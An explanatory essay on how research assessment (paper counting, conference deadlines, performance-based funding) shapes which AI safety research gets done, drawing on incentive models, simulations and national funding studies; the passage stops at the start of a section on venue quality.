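# How research assessment incentives shape which AI safety work gets done

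## What are research assessment incentives, and who assesses AI safety research?

Research assessment is any procedure for judging research or researchers in order to allocate money, jobs, promotion or standing. Assessors include tenure committees, grant panels, managers writing annual reviews and ministries dividing a budget among universities. Researchers usually know what their assessors look at, which gives them reasons, called assessment incentives, to prioritize some kinds of work over others. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, though the field's boundary varies between studies of it. Safety researchers work in universities, AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes, where assessors want different things.

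A hypothetical but ordinary case is a doctoral student in machine learning with about two years left. She could spend six months on a new attack, a way of wording requests so that a chatbot gives answers its developer trained it to refuse. Or she could spend eighteen months measuring how well a developer's safeguards hold up after several model updates, against attackers who have had time to practise. A regulator needs the second result before deciding whether to make such safeguards compulsory. The attack would probably bring her a conference paper within the year and leave time for another. The longer study might produce one paper, late, possibly in a form no conference would accept. Nobody has told her to avoid the regulator's question, and she may think it the more important of the two, but she will soon be applying for jobs, and her publications will count.

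A hiring committee that judges a researcher mainly by the number of her papers, perhaps weighted by venue, is using output counting. A venue is the journal, conference, preprint server, website or forum that carries a piece of research. She could raise her count without doing more research by salami-slicing, which means splitting one body of results into several papers when fewer would have served readers better. For example, she might publish an attack on one model, the same attack on a second model, and a small defence as three separate papers. Choices like hers, made across the field, together produce its research portfolio, which is the distribution of effort over topics.

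The regulator's study is decision-relevant, meaning that its result could change a choice someone faces, such as whether to release a model, add a safeguard, write a rule or fund a project. Whether a study is decision-relevant depends on whose decision is meant. An engineer who has to patch the chatbot next week would get more from the attack paper. Someone who mainly fears that AI systems will escape human control will also want different studies from someone who mainly fears that AI will help people commit fraud or build weapons. So a complaint that researchers neglect decision-relevant work is too vague to assess unless it says which decision the work would inform.

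### From a national formula to one person's choice

The student's incentives may start with government funding rules. Under performance-based research funding, a government divides public money among universities according to measured research results. Jonkers and Zacharewicz (2016), in *Research Performance Based Funding Systems*, found that most EU member states had such a scheme. Many used a formula based on publications or citations. Others relied on experts who read the work, sometimes alongside citation data. The governments wanted to improve research and concentrate money in the institutions that did it best.

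The incentive passes from the ministry through a university budget office, a department and a hiring or promotion committee before it reaches the student, and it can weaken at any of these steps. Jonkers and Zacharewicz point out that countries differ in how much money depends on results and in how far the scheme limits a university's autonomy. If the formula determines a twentieth of the budget, and the university divides that money among departments by student numbers, a hiring committee may never notice the formula.

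In Hungary, a change in how research is assessed had reached only some universities and doctoral schools. According to *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026), papers at highly ranked computing conferences were added in 2026 to the indicators in the funding contract of HUN-REN, the national network of research institutes. Some universities adopted similar targets, but the team knew of only three doctoral schools whose regulations explicitly recognised such papers. For students at other schools, journal articles remained the main route to a PhD and later to grants.

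An incentive can also become stronger as it passes from institutions to individuals, because committees turn quantities, such as paper counts, into thresholds. One more paper may bring a university a trivial sum, but it can determine whether a student gets a doctorate. Tapolcai and colleagues report that the Technion in Israel requires doctoral students to have one first-author paper at a conference of the highest rank before they can defend.

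An assessor can also create incentives without funding anyone. CSRankings, a website, ranks computer science institutions by their faculty's publications at selective conferences. Under the scoring described in the blog post *a few thoughts on csrankings org* (2017), a solo paper at a listed conference earns one point, two co-authors get half a point each, and a paper anywhere else earns zero. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026), a paper on software engineering, describes a feedback loop in which university rankings push promotion policies toward counting selective publications. Faculty then send more papers to selective conferences, which become even more selective, and the rejected papers are resubmitted. According to the paper, the resulting volume of papers means that new PhDs need ten or more in good places to get an interview. This loop is a proposed mechanism for a neighbouring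 field, but all of its elements are also present in machine learning.

At the lowest level, assessment incentives affect how individual researchers plan their careers. Tapolcai and colleagues say young Hungarian computer scientists must choose between journal papers, which count at home, and top conference papers, which count abroad. Of the 56 researchers with the strongest conference records in their data, 43 now work outside Hungary. Domestic rules may have helped to drive them out, but better pay abroad would produce the same pattern, and the data cannot separate the two.

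### Why machine learning runs on conference deadlines

In most sciences the student would send her paper to a journal, on any day of the year. Computer scientists turned to conferences decades ago. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman for the Computing Research Association (a North American body of departments and laboratories), gave the reasons. A conference paper reached print in about seven months, against one to two years for a journal article, and got four or five reviews rather than two or three. Its authors also presented it to their peers. Tapolcai and colleagues add that companies like conferences, and help pay for them, because they can survey a year's main results in one place. The association's current position, set out in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*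 (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), is that conference publication is "on par with or preferred to journals".

A conference's fixed date limits the time available for peer review. When some authors asked for another chance to reply during review, the programme chairs of NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) replied in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that the extra weeks would derail conference planning. NeurIPS is one of the field's three leading general venues, along with ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

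The NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML deadlines are spread across the year. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May for papers and 24 September for decisions. ICLR's call for its 2027 meeting gave a deadline of 25 September, and ICML lists 22 January 2027. A new deadline therefore arrives about every four months, and ICLR warns authors that it makes no accommodations for missing its deadlines. A six-month project fits this calendar, but a student on an eighteen-month project would pass four or five deadlines, perhaps with nothing to submit.

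Conference deadlines probably also affect where papers go. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) tracked the 1,678 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, of which 414 appeared at the conference. Among the rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, the largest group, 72, went to AAAI, another AI conference, whose submission deadline was six days after NeurIPS announced its decisions.

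Researchers can avoid deadlines by submitting to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* or the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which review papers all year round. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers from these two journals and the *Annals of Statistics* to its December meeting, far fewer than the 5,290 papers that the NeurIPS main track accepted in 2025.

### What a main-track paper is worth

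Those 5,290 papers came from 21,575 submissions, an acceptance rate of about 25%. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or 27%, and ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions. These figures are for the main track, the part of a conference with the strictest review. Workshop papers usually count for much less.

The value of a publication venue depends on the assessor, but Tapolcai and colleagues have estimated it using the CORE ranking, an Australian list that grades computing conferences from A* down to C. A paper at an A* conference, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, counts as 1. An A paper counts as 1/3, a B paper as 1/6, a C paper as 1/9, and a paper at an unranked conference as 1/15. An A paper gets 1/3 because A* conferences publish about 6% of all conference papers, while A* and A conferences together publish about 17%, roughly three times as many. In the team's experience, three points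 give a researcher a strong chance of an international post, and twelve are competitive at leading universities. The scale does not cover reports delivered to regulators. The weights rest on an assumption about how much effort each grade demands and were not fitted to actual hiring decisions, so they are best read as informed insiders' estimates of relative value.

The chairs of the ICLR conference list four purposes of peer review in their explanation of the 2027 submission rules, and one is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. They argue that a paper's true impact may take years to show, and that acceptance provides a signal in the meantime. They also report that competition for academic and industry jobs pushes even established researchers to produce more papers, now with AI tools, than the conference can review. They responded by capping each author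 at 20 submissions, though they call that number unreasonably high.

Acceptance is a fairly noisy signal of a paper's quality. In the NeurIPS 2014 data, reviewers' quality scores did not predict how often accepted papers were later cited, and the most-cited rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, and the data come from a single conference more than a decade ago. Still, a committee that treats one acceptance as proof of quality is relying on weak evidence.

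Committees have better methods than counting publications. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, recommend about three outside letters for a hiring decision and four or five for a promotion, from experts who have a few representative papers to read. They write that venue is a useful indicator but "not definitive", the same words the association's memo used in 1999. They also explain why counting persists after a quarter of a century of such advice. The field has grown so broad, and people publish so much, that some reviewers can no longer evaluate a colleague's whole record, so they count publications instead. Some committees do receive this kind of advice. Under Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, the department gives the association's document to the college's tenure committee along with each candidate's file.

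Norms for how many papers researchers publish vary widely. Amato and colleagues note that a PhD yields two or three papers in some areas of computing, while in others a student may publish several a year. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the number of AI papers per faculty member at leading conferences doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 a year. They divide by faculty alone, so adding students to research groups would raise the figure even if no individual wrote papers any faster.

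### Four settings, four kinds of assessor

Many people who work on AI safety are never assessed by a tenure committee. The closest thing to a side-by-side comparison of employers comes from trust and safety, a neighbouring field that studies how people abuse online services to harm others. In *Bridging Boundaries*, Menking, Elswah and colleagues (2025) drew on their own careers in universities, companies, nonprofits and a government agency to describe what each rewards. They say much more about rewards than about penalties, so the last column of the table mostly gives the reward that someone would miss out on if their work were judged poorly.

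| Setting | Who judges | What they look at | Over what period | What happens to someone judged badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Hiring, tenure and grant committees, advised by outside experts | Papers, venues, citations, grants | Yearly or half-yearly deadlines for venues and grants; several years for a PhD or tenure case | No interview, no grant or no tenure |
| AI company | Managers and the teams that use the work | Effect on products or revenue, performance targets, studies completed | Weeks to months, following product releases | No promotion, raise or stock; managers may set the findings aside |
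| Nonprofit | Funders and the board | Media attention, influence on policy, new grants | Several reports a year, timed to grant deadlines | The grant ends, and perhaps the job with it |
| Government institute | Agency heads, policy advisers, lawyers, legislative staff | Neutrality, sound methods, use in a rule or policy | Mostly within a calendar year, following political and regulatory timetables | The work goes unused or does not get clearance for publication |

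The table is only a starting point, because it rests on seven people's experience and its company row describes technology firms in general. Menking and colleagues name exceptions, such as Microsoft Research Cambridge, where staff may also try to contribute to a scientific field. The safety teams at some AI companies look more like these exceptions.

Even so, the comparison shows that researchers who leave universities may still be judged by how much they produce. Companies may count studies per quarter. Menking and colleagues report that nonprofit researchers often feel more pressure to publish than academics do, because each grant comes with promised reports. Government researchers have no quota of articles, but most of their projects have to finish within the year. The student's eighteen-month study would be awkward for three of the four employers, and possibly for the regulator's own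 research staff, unless the topic were pressing enough to get an extended timeline.

### Two questions

Critics of output counting often conflate two questions: whether assessment changes the work people do, and whether it changes that work for the worse. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second. Deadlines make people finish things, a published attack lets every developer test for the same weakness, and some long studies deserve to lose out to short ones.

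Guidance documents, conference statistics and insiders' accounts show what assessors reward. Showing that these rewards change which topics researchers choose requires comparing researchers under different rules, or before and after a rule change. Most such comparisons come from other sciences.

The second question is harder to answer, even at the scale of whole countries. Jonkers and Zacharewicz found that every EU member state without a consistent rise in citation impact over a decade also lacked performance-based funding. This is limited evidence in favour of assessment, because some countries without a clear scheme, including the Netherlands and Switzerland, did very well, and some of the weaker performers were short of money or losing scientists to other countries. Citation impact also measures how much other researchers use work, and a regulator may need something quite different.

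## Why would counting outputs change what researchers work on?

Most of the reasons to expect that counting papers redirects research come from mathematical models and simulations, which show what follows from certain assumptions but not how often they hold. Good data also support one mechanism, the race to publish first, but they come from biologists who study protein shapes, not from AI safety.

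### When an employer can measure only part of the job

Supporters of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores expect the teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever is on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built an economic model in which the critics can be right even if the test is perfectly accurate.

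In the model's simplest version, an employee divides her effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. For the doctoral student choosing between a quick attack paper and a long study of safeguards, t₁ could be the effort that produces papers and t₂ the effort that makes her results useful to a regulator. Her effort has a private cost, C(t₁, t₂), and brings her employer a benefit, B(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only a noisy measure of the first task, x = t₁ + ε, and pays a fixed wage plus α₁ for every unit of x. She works on the measured task until one more unit of effort costs her α₁, and on the unmeasured task until one more unit would cost her anything at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so she does some unmeasured work without extra pay.

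If the employer raises α₁, the model's equations imply that effort on the unmeasured task changes at the rate

∂t₂/∂α₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The paired subscripts mark second derivatives of the cost function. C₁₂ measures how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The denominator is positive. When the tasks compete for her time, C₁₂ is also positive, so stronger pay for papers draws effort away from usefulness. When doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, so stronger pay for papers increases effort on both.

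The employer's best rate of pay for the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on each task, r is the employee's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measure. The numerator is the value of more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1, C₁₂ is 0.5 and the measure has no noise. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best rate is 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much, so that B₂ is 2, the best rate is zero, and the employer should not reward paper counts even though they are measured perfectly.

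Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a more extreme case, in which workers can move effort freely between tasks and the job is worthless unless some effort goes to the unmeasured task. Any pay tied to measured output then reduces unmeasured effort to nothing, so a fixed wage is best. Their other remedy is to give one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. Research is hard to split this way when the two tasks are doing an experiment quickly and doing it carefully.

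They consider the model best suited to pay that covers a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A tenure committee makes one large decision after several years, often by comparing rivals, so the direction of the effect probably applies to universities better than the formula does.

### Two kinds of project

The table puts numbers on the student's choice to make it easier to examine. All the numbers are invented, as is the unit "decision value", which stands for how much a result improves somebody's decision.

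| | Type A: short projects | Type B: long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in three years | 6 | 2 |
| Chance of a paper, per attempt | 60% | 30% |
| Decision value | 1 unit per attempt | 20 units per success |
| Expected papers | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected decision value | 6 units | 12 units |
| Chance of ending with no paper | 0.4% | 49% |

Type B work is twice as valuable to decision-makers as type A but yields a sixth as many papers. If the student wants the highest expected score from her assessors, she will switch to type B only if each B paper counts more than six times as much as an A paper. Weighting by venue might not be enough to make her switch. On Tapolcai and colleagues' scale, a paper at a top conference counts three times as much as one a grade lower, so type A would still score higher even if every B paper reached a top conference and every A paper landed a grade lower.

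A weight of six is also too low if she dislikes taking risks with her career. Economists often represent this dislike by assuming that each additional point matters less than the one before. If, for example, her satisfaction grows with the square root of her score, a B paper needs a weight of about 11.6.

Weighting may never be enough if the committee uses a threshold. Suppose it interviews anyone with at least three points, and an A paper earns one. Someone doing A projects reaches three points 82% of the time. Someone doing B projects has no paper 49% of the time, so her chance of an interview cannot exceed 51%, however heavily the committee weights her papers. Giving her more time helps more, because over six years, with four attempts, her chance of having no paper falls to 24%. Mixing projects also helps. One B project and three A projects in the original three years give 2.1 expected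 papers, 9 units of value and less than a 5% chance of having no paper.

The case for type B assumes that a successful project is worth 20 units, a number a real assessor would have trouble establishing. The two types break even at 10. If a successful B project were worth only 8, type A would be the better use of three years, and a committee that counted papers would be steering the student correctly.

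### A field can change when nobody in it does

The student so far has responded to incentives, but counting papers can change what a field works on even if nobody responds. Suppose a hundred researchers, half doing A projects and half doing B, all keep working on what they like. After three years, employers keep those with at least three papers. About 41 of the 50 A researchers keep their jobs. None of the B researchers do, because their two attempts produce at most two papers. The field now works entirely on A projects, although no one has changed topic. This is a selection effect, meaning that the work changes because of who stays and gets hired.

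In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated a process like this for research methods. In their model, 100 laboratories tested hypotheses, 10% of which were true. Each laboratory started with an 80% chance of detecting a true hypothesis and a 5% chance of wrongly confirming a false one. Each also had an effort level from 1 to 100, which started at 75. More effort reduced false positives but slowed the laboratory's work. Journals published all new positive results and no new negative ones.

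Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million steps each. At each step, the program drew ten laboratories at random and closed the oldest. It then drew ten more, and the one with the most accumulated credit founded a new laboratory, which inherited its parent's methods with occasional small mutations. No laboratory cheated or planned anything, but average effort still fell toward the minimum because careless laboratories published more and so founded more new ones.

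The model's formulas show how strongly counting papers rewards low effort. A laboratory with an effort of 1 publishes nearly nine times as many papers as one with an effort of 75, but about 88% of its positive results are false, compared with about 36%. Because it starts more studies, it publishes roughly 60% more true findings per step. It also publishes about twenty times as many false ones as the careful laboratory, and a reader cannot tell which findings are true.

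Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether replication could stop the decline in effort. In one set of runs, a failed replication reduced the original laboratory's payoff by 100 times what the finding had added. In another, half of all studies were replications. Effort declined more slowly but still reached its minimum, because some careless laboratories always escaped detection and had the best records. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and got the same main result, but also found a coding error. Once this was fixed, laboratories at first did almost nothing but replications, which were certain to be published, and did them carelessly. They returned to new hypotheses when effort had fallen far enough to make positive results easy to get.

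The outcome depends on how the model treats the choice of hypothesis. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories draw hypotheses blindly. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let laboratories spend effort on theory, which raised the chance that a hypothesis was true from 1% to as much as 25%. A second stable outcome then appeared, with high effort and few false positives, because laboratories that put in less effort picked worse hypotheses and had less to publish. When every laboratory got the better hypotheses without the effort, effort collapsed as before. Publication pressure can therefore sustain careful work if publishable results depend on care. Neither simulation can establish whether they do in a given field.

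Both simulations model how carefully people work, so applying them to choice of topic is a short extrapolation. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that researchers drawn to difficult questions may end up without jobs. They also cite a study of junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, which found that new recruits had an average of 22 publications in 2013, compared with 12.5 in 2005. Selection depends on a rising bar like this, which would also give ambitious students a reason to change their plans.

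Researchers who deliberately respond to incentives can produce the same pattern as selection. Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, calculated that researchers trying to maximise their career success should spend most of their effort looking for novel results with small studies, which would have only a 10% to 40% chance of detecting a real effect. About half of what they published would be wrong. Whether the cause is deliberate response or selection matters most for fixing the problem. People who respond to a rule can adapt to a new one within a project or two, whereas a field shaped by selection has to wait for new people, who will be trained by its senior members.

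### Why a failed project looks like an idle one

When a researcher fails, a hiring committee reading their CV cannot easily tell whether they tried something difficult or did very little. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), a theoretical paper on how researchers choose questions, gives this as one reason for not rewarding searches that find nothing. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, worked out how this uncertainty affects which projects researchers choose.

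In one model, scientists choose how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. Riskier projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. Scientists find effort a burden and the community cannot see it, so the community has to reward published results, or nobody would have a reason to work hard. Scientists whose projects fail miss out on that reward, which discourages them from taking on risky projects. The community could offset this with very large rewards for major discoveries, but scientists would then face a high chance of getting almost nothing. They prefer a flatter scale of rewards, which leads them to choose less risky projects.

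In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), where e is effort and r is risk, both between 0 and 1. The average value of a published result is r. Expected output is therefore e × r × (1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when e = 1 and r = 0.5. Under the reward scheme that the scientists themselves prefer, output is about 0.203, or 19% lower. That scheme still rewards better papers more. If every publication received the same reward, scientists in this example would consider only their chance of publishing and choose projects with no risk and no value.

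If the community could observe effort, the problem would disappear, even if risk were still hidden. The community could reward everyone who worked hard equally, whether or not their projects succeeded. This is a reason to expect an employer who watches the work to behave differently, unless the employer simply defers to publication records. Gross and Bergstrom exclude very large collaborations from their argument because effort there is visible.

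The model has one kind of scientist doing one project. Real researchers can combine safe and risky work, as in the mixed plan above, and can often salvage something publishable from a failure. Gross and Bergstrom prove that rewards push risk below its most productive level only when effort affects the chance of publication and nothing else. For the more realistic case, where effort also affects other things, they give an example and expect the same result, but don't prove it. Their conclusion would still apply if a committee of experts read every paper carefully instead of counting papers, because the committee would still be judging results.

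### Races to publish first

A researcher can also lose credit if somebody else finishes first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model two scientists who may be working on the same problem without knowing of each other's progress. Each decides how long to spend on the project before publishing. More time improves the work but raises the chance of coming second and getting less credit. Important problems attract more competitors, so the model predicts that researchers will hurry most, and do their worst work, on the questions their field values most.

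Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. It records when each team reached certain milestones and how well each structure fits the experimental data, so the quality of the work can be measured separately from the importance of the topic. They predicted each protein's importance from features known in advance, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. Teams finished the more important structures over two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

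To check whether important proteins are simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose mission was to cover a wide variety of proteins and who published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Quality also fell with importance in these groups, but less steeply than in other teams. The difference suggests that competition lowers quality by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens projects by more than four months. This is causal evidence if any hidden difficulty affected both kinds of team equally.

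They also ran a survey experiment in which some structural biologists read that a rival was probably working on the same project, and others read that a rival was unlikely. The first group said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the second, and planned slightly fewer quality checks. Researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar answers. However, fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied, and those who did were all describing a hypothetical project.

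Scientists overestimate the penalty for losing a race to publish. In a companion article, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined 1,611 races in which both teams had finished before either had published. The losers' papers received 21% fewer citations, while surveyed scientists had expected a gap of 59%. Losing projects were only 2.6% less likely to be published at all, so a committee that only counted papers would see little difference between winners and losers. Most of the citation gap came from the winners' papers appearing in better journals, so the incentive to race comes from weighting papers by venue.

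Races concentrate researchers on questions the field already agrees are important, and shorten the time spent on each. Whether that harms a decision-maker depends on how they use the results. A rough protein structure may be enough to show what the protein does, but designing a drug around it takes a more detailed one. About 35% of the structures from competitive teams missed a commonly proposed cutoff for resolution. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

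The mechanism requires a field where researchers agree on which problems are unsolved. A student has much more reason to rush when thirty other groups are attacking the same chatbot than when working on a question the student invented.

### The case for counting

Assessors who stop counting outputs have to judge researchers some other way, such as by reputation, and the alternatives have faults too. In Hill and Stein's races between a well-known laboratory and an obscure one, the well-known laboratory received 65% of the two papers' citations when it published first, but the obscure laboratory received only 46% when it did. A plain count would have credited each laboratory with one paper, while a committee relying on reputation alone would have undervalued the obscure one. This does not show that counting makes hiring fairer, and weighting the count by venue or citations brings back some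 of the favouritism.

The other traditional worry is that researchers will be idle unless they are rewarded for results. Gross and Bergstrom's model supports this, since its scientists do no work without some such reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that employees like working up to a point, which is probably truer of people who chose research over better-paid jobs. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, a study of how scientists choose problems, lists curiosity, reputation and outside demand for results among their motives, and ranks salary and prizes lower. A student who cares about the regulator's question has a reason to pursue it that doesn't depend on the assessment formula. Reputation can help her as well, if colleagues remember one important result longer than six minor ones. Smaldino and McElreath accept that publication volume is rarely the only factor in a career,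 and that other factors may be enough to keep standards high in some fields.

These motives do more to keep researchers from changing their work to raise their output counts than to keep those counts from influencing who gets hired. A devoted researcher may ignore the count and do the long study, then fail to get the job because they have too few outputs.

The most serious objection is that publishable work and useful work may largely be the same. Writing a paper forces a researcher to state a claim that others can check, and a method built for a quick paper may make a long study feasible. In the multitask model, this corresponds to a negative C₁₂, where rewarding papers produces more papers and more useful work. The theory does not establish which case is typical. It probably varies by topic, so counting does little harm where each useful result fits naturally into a paper, and more where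 the useful product is a long-running measurement, a maintained tool or a confidential report.

### What each mechanism would leave in the data

If researchers are shifting effort toward whatever assessors measure, individuals should change their work soon after the assessment rules change. The change should be largest among those close to a threshold and small among those whose jobs are safe. Unmeasured work should shrink while measured work grows. If both grow, doing one probably helps with the other.

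Selection would change the field's mix of topics and methods, while individual researchers would change little. The mix would shift as new cohorts arrived, and people who left the field would differ in topic or method from those who stayed. The pattern would also outlast the rule, because the people hired under it would still be there.

Risk aversion should narrow the spread of results more than it changes the average, with fewer outright failures and fewer major successes. Researchers with long contracts, or with employers who can see their effort, should attempt more difficult projects. Comparing tenured with untenured staff would not isolate the effect of job security, however, because secure jobs may go to people of a particular temperament. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) surveyed professors and found that those who take more risks in their personal lives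 also see their research as riskier.

If researchers raced to publish first, they would release similar papers close together on the questions their field considers most promising. That work would be quicker and rougher than work on neglected questions, though the difference would be smaller for teams with little stake in being first.

On its own, a rise in the number of papers would be consistent with several of these explanations, but also with researchers doing the same work as before and splitting it into more papers.

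## What do researchers do when funding follows publication counts?

When a government pays universities for publications, the universities usually publish more. Researchers disagree about whether the universities also publish in worse venues, and there is little evidence that they split their results into more papers. None of the studies concern AI safety. Most compare a country's publications before and after a reform, so it is hard to separate the reform's effect from the effects of other changes at the time, such as changes in research budgets and the number of authors on a typical paper.

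### More papers

Australia came close to pure output counting. Its government set aside about 5% of its block grant to universities for research and, from the early 1990s, divided that money by a formula. The formula at first counted only the research income that universities earned from outside, but the government added publications in 1995.

In *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (2004), Linda Butler, who studied science through publication and citation records, calculated how much money a paper earned an Australian university. The main funding scheme distributed A$218.6 million in 1996, 12.5% of it based on publications. After some early revisions, the scheme counted a refereed article, a refereed conference paper or a book chapter as one unit and a book as five, regardless of the venue's prestige. One unit earned a university A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002,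 by which time the government was distributing much more money by formula. Universities had to prove that a journal used peer review unless the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), a company that compiled citation indexes, already listed it, so indexed journals were the easiest place to earn units.

Australian universities published 37,721 papers in the journals of ISI's Science Citation Index in 1988–92 and 60,014 in 1996–2000. Butler checked whether something other than the funding formula explained the increase. The colleges and institutes of technology that became universities under a 1988 reform accounted for less than a third of the growth. Staff numbers rose no faster than they had before. Hospitals, government agencies and CSIRO, the national research organisation, were not subject to the formula, and their output showed no turning point in the early 1990s. University output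 grew in every field she examined.

The comparison with hospitals and agencies makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after study. Something changed in the universities but not in the rest of Australian science, and the formula is an obvious candidate. It is still surprising that the formula could have had such a large effect, because publications determined well under 1% of the block grant. *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, whose papers had earned it, which may explain the effect.

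The Norwegian Publication Indicator also ties a small sum to publications, distributing about 2% of the funding for universities and colleges according to publication points. Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*, found that total points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012. The number of Norwegian papers in the Web of Science, a large citation database, rose by 69%. That growth had begun before the indicator, and research funding increased sharply over the same years. But points rose faster than funding, and the evaluators concluded that the indicator had probably contributed.

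Most of the growth came from people who had seldom published. The number of researchers with at least one publication in a given year almost tripled, while research staff grew by only about 21%. Among those who published, average points fell by 9%, probably because they co-authored more papers. The evaluators also found that departments that already cared about publishing paid less attention to the indicator.

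Norwegian publication output kept rising steadily even though the money attached to each publication point fell considerably. Prestige and management probably mattered more than the payment. The indicator's designers had warned that it was unsuitable for judging individuals, but universities used it to monitor staff, set targets for each researcher and publish comparisons of points.

The UK provides better evidence of cause and effect, though from a different kind of scheme. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade each department's research, and the grades determine part of its funding. The version completed in 2014 increased the reward for work judged "world-leading" and stopped paying for the two lowest grades. *Performance-based research funding* (Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effect of this change on economics and business research,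 using 145,536 articles from 81 British and 121 American universities.

Banal-Estañol and colleagues used the synthetic control method because British and American universities had followed different trends before the reform, which would have made a simple comparison of averages misleading. For each British university, they constructed a weighted mix of American universities whose combined publication record closely matched that university's record from 2001 to 2008. A mix might be 70% one American university and 30% another. The American universities faced no comparable scheme, so the mix's record after 2008 estimates what the British university would have published without the REF. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the team repeated the procedure on American universities as though they had undergone the reform.

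British universities published more than their matched counterparts between 2009 and 2014, especially in the last three years. Their output in top journals also rose, but by less. There was no general shift from economics to business topics. Publications per author did not change significantly because the number of authors also grew. The universities seem to have responded by hiring more people who published, or by getting more of their existing staff to publish. If the people they hired would have written the same papers elsewhere, the Research Excellence Framework (REF) moved research between institutions and created little new research.

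The rules of the REF may explain why individual authors did not publish faster. A university could usually submit only four pieces of work per researcher for a six-year period, so a fifth paper brought in no extra funding unless it was better than one of the first four. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when every extra paper counts. The method also cannot separate the effect of the REF from that of anything else that affected only British universities, such as the much higher cap on tuition fees in England from 2012. Because an earlier assessment scheme already existed, the study measures the effect of strengthening incentives rather than introducing them.

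Two other studies, which Banal-Estañol and colleagues summarise, suggest that the effects may fade or differ between researchers. Checchi et al. (2019) compared changes in OECD countries that introduced performance-based funding with changes in those that did not, 31 countries in all, and found that introducing it raised the number of publications only temporarily. Carli and colleagues (2019) observed that Italy's national scheme may have helped less prominent academics do excellent work while slightly reducing the output of the most outstanding ones. Similarly, in Norway, the people who had published least responded most.

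Some countries and universities have paid researchers directly for publishing papers. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) compared submissions to the journal *Science* before and after countries introduced publication incentives. According to Banal-Estañol and colleagues, they found increases in both submissions and published papers. In *Performance-based incentives, research evaluation systems and the trickle-down of bad science*, the economist Alberto Baccini, a critic of research assessment, cites the same work for a less favourable result. He reports that in China, where researchers could earn cash for papers, a growing number of submissions to top journals were rejected. Because *Science* can publish only a limited number of papers, a cash bonus may add more to reviewers' work than to published knowledge.

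Baccini also links the Chinese rewards, which the government restricted in 2020, to fraud. In 2017 the journal *Tumor Biology* retracted 107 papers because of faked peer reviews, and the Chinese government investigated and found 486 authors guilty of misconduct. Researchers in China also needed papers for promotion, so the case cannot show how much of the fraud was due to cash. It also doesn't show that fraud was common among the many researchers who received bonuses.

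From 1989, a national commission in Spain gave researchers a salary supplement for publishing in prestigious journals, mainly those ranked by citations in roughly the top third of their subject. Butler (2004) cites Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues (2003), who found that Spanish output in indexed journals then rose well above its long-term trend. She considered the scheme a success because it achieved Spain's aim of publishing more in international journals. Australia's scheme, by contrast, rewarded quantity even though it was meant to reward quality.

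### Better or worse venues

Butler and her later critics agree that Australia published more. They disagree about whether the research got worse.

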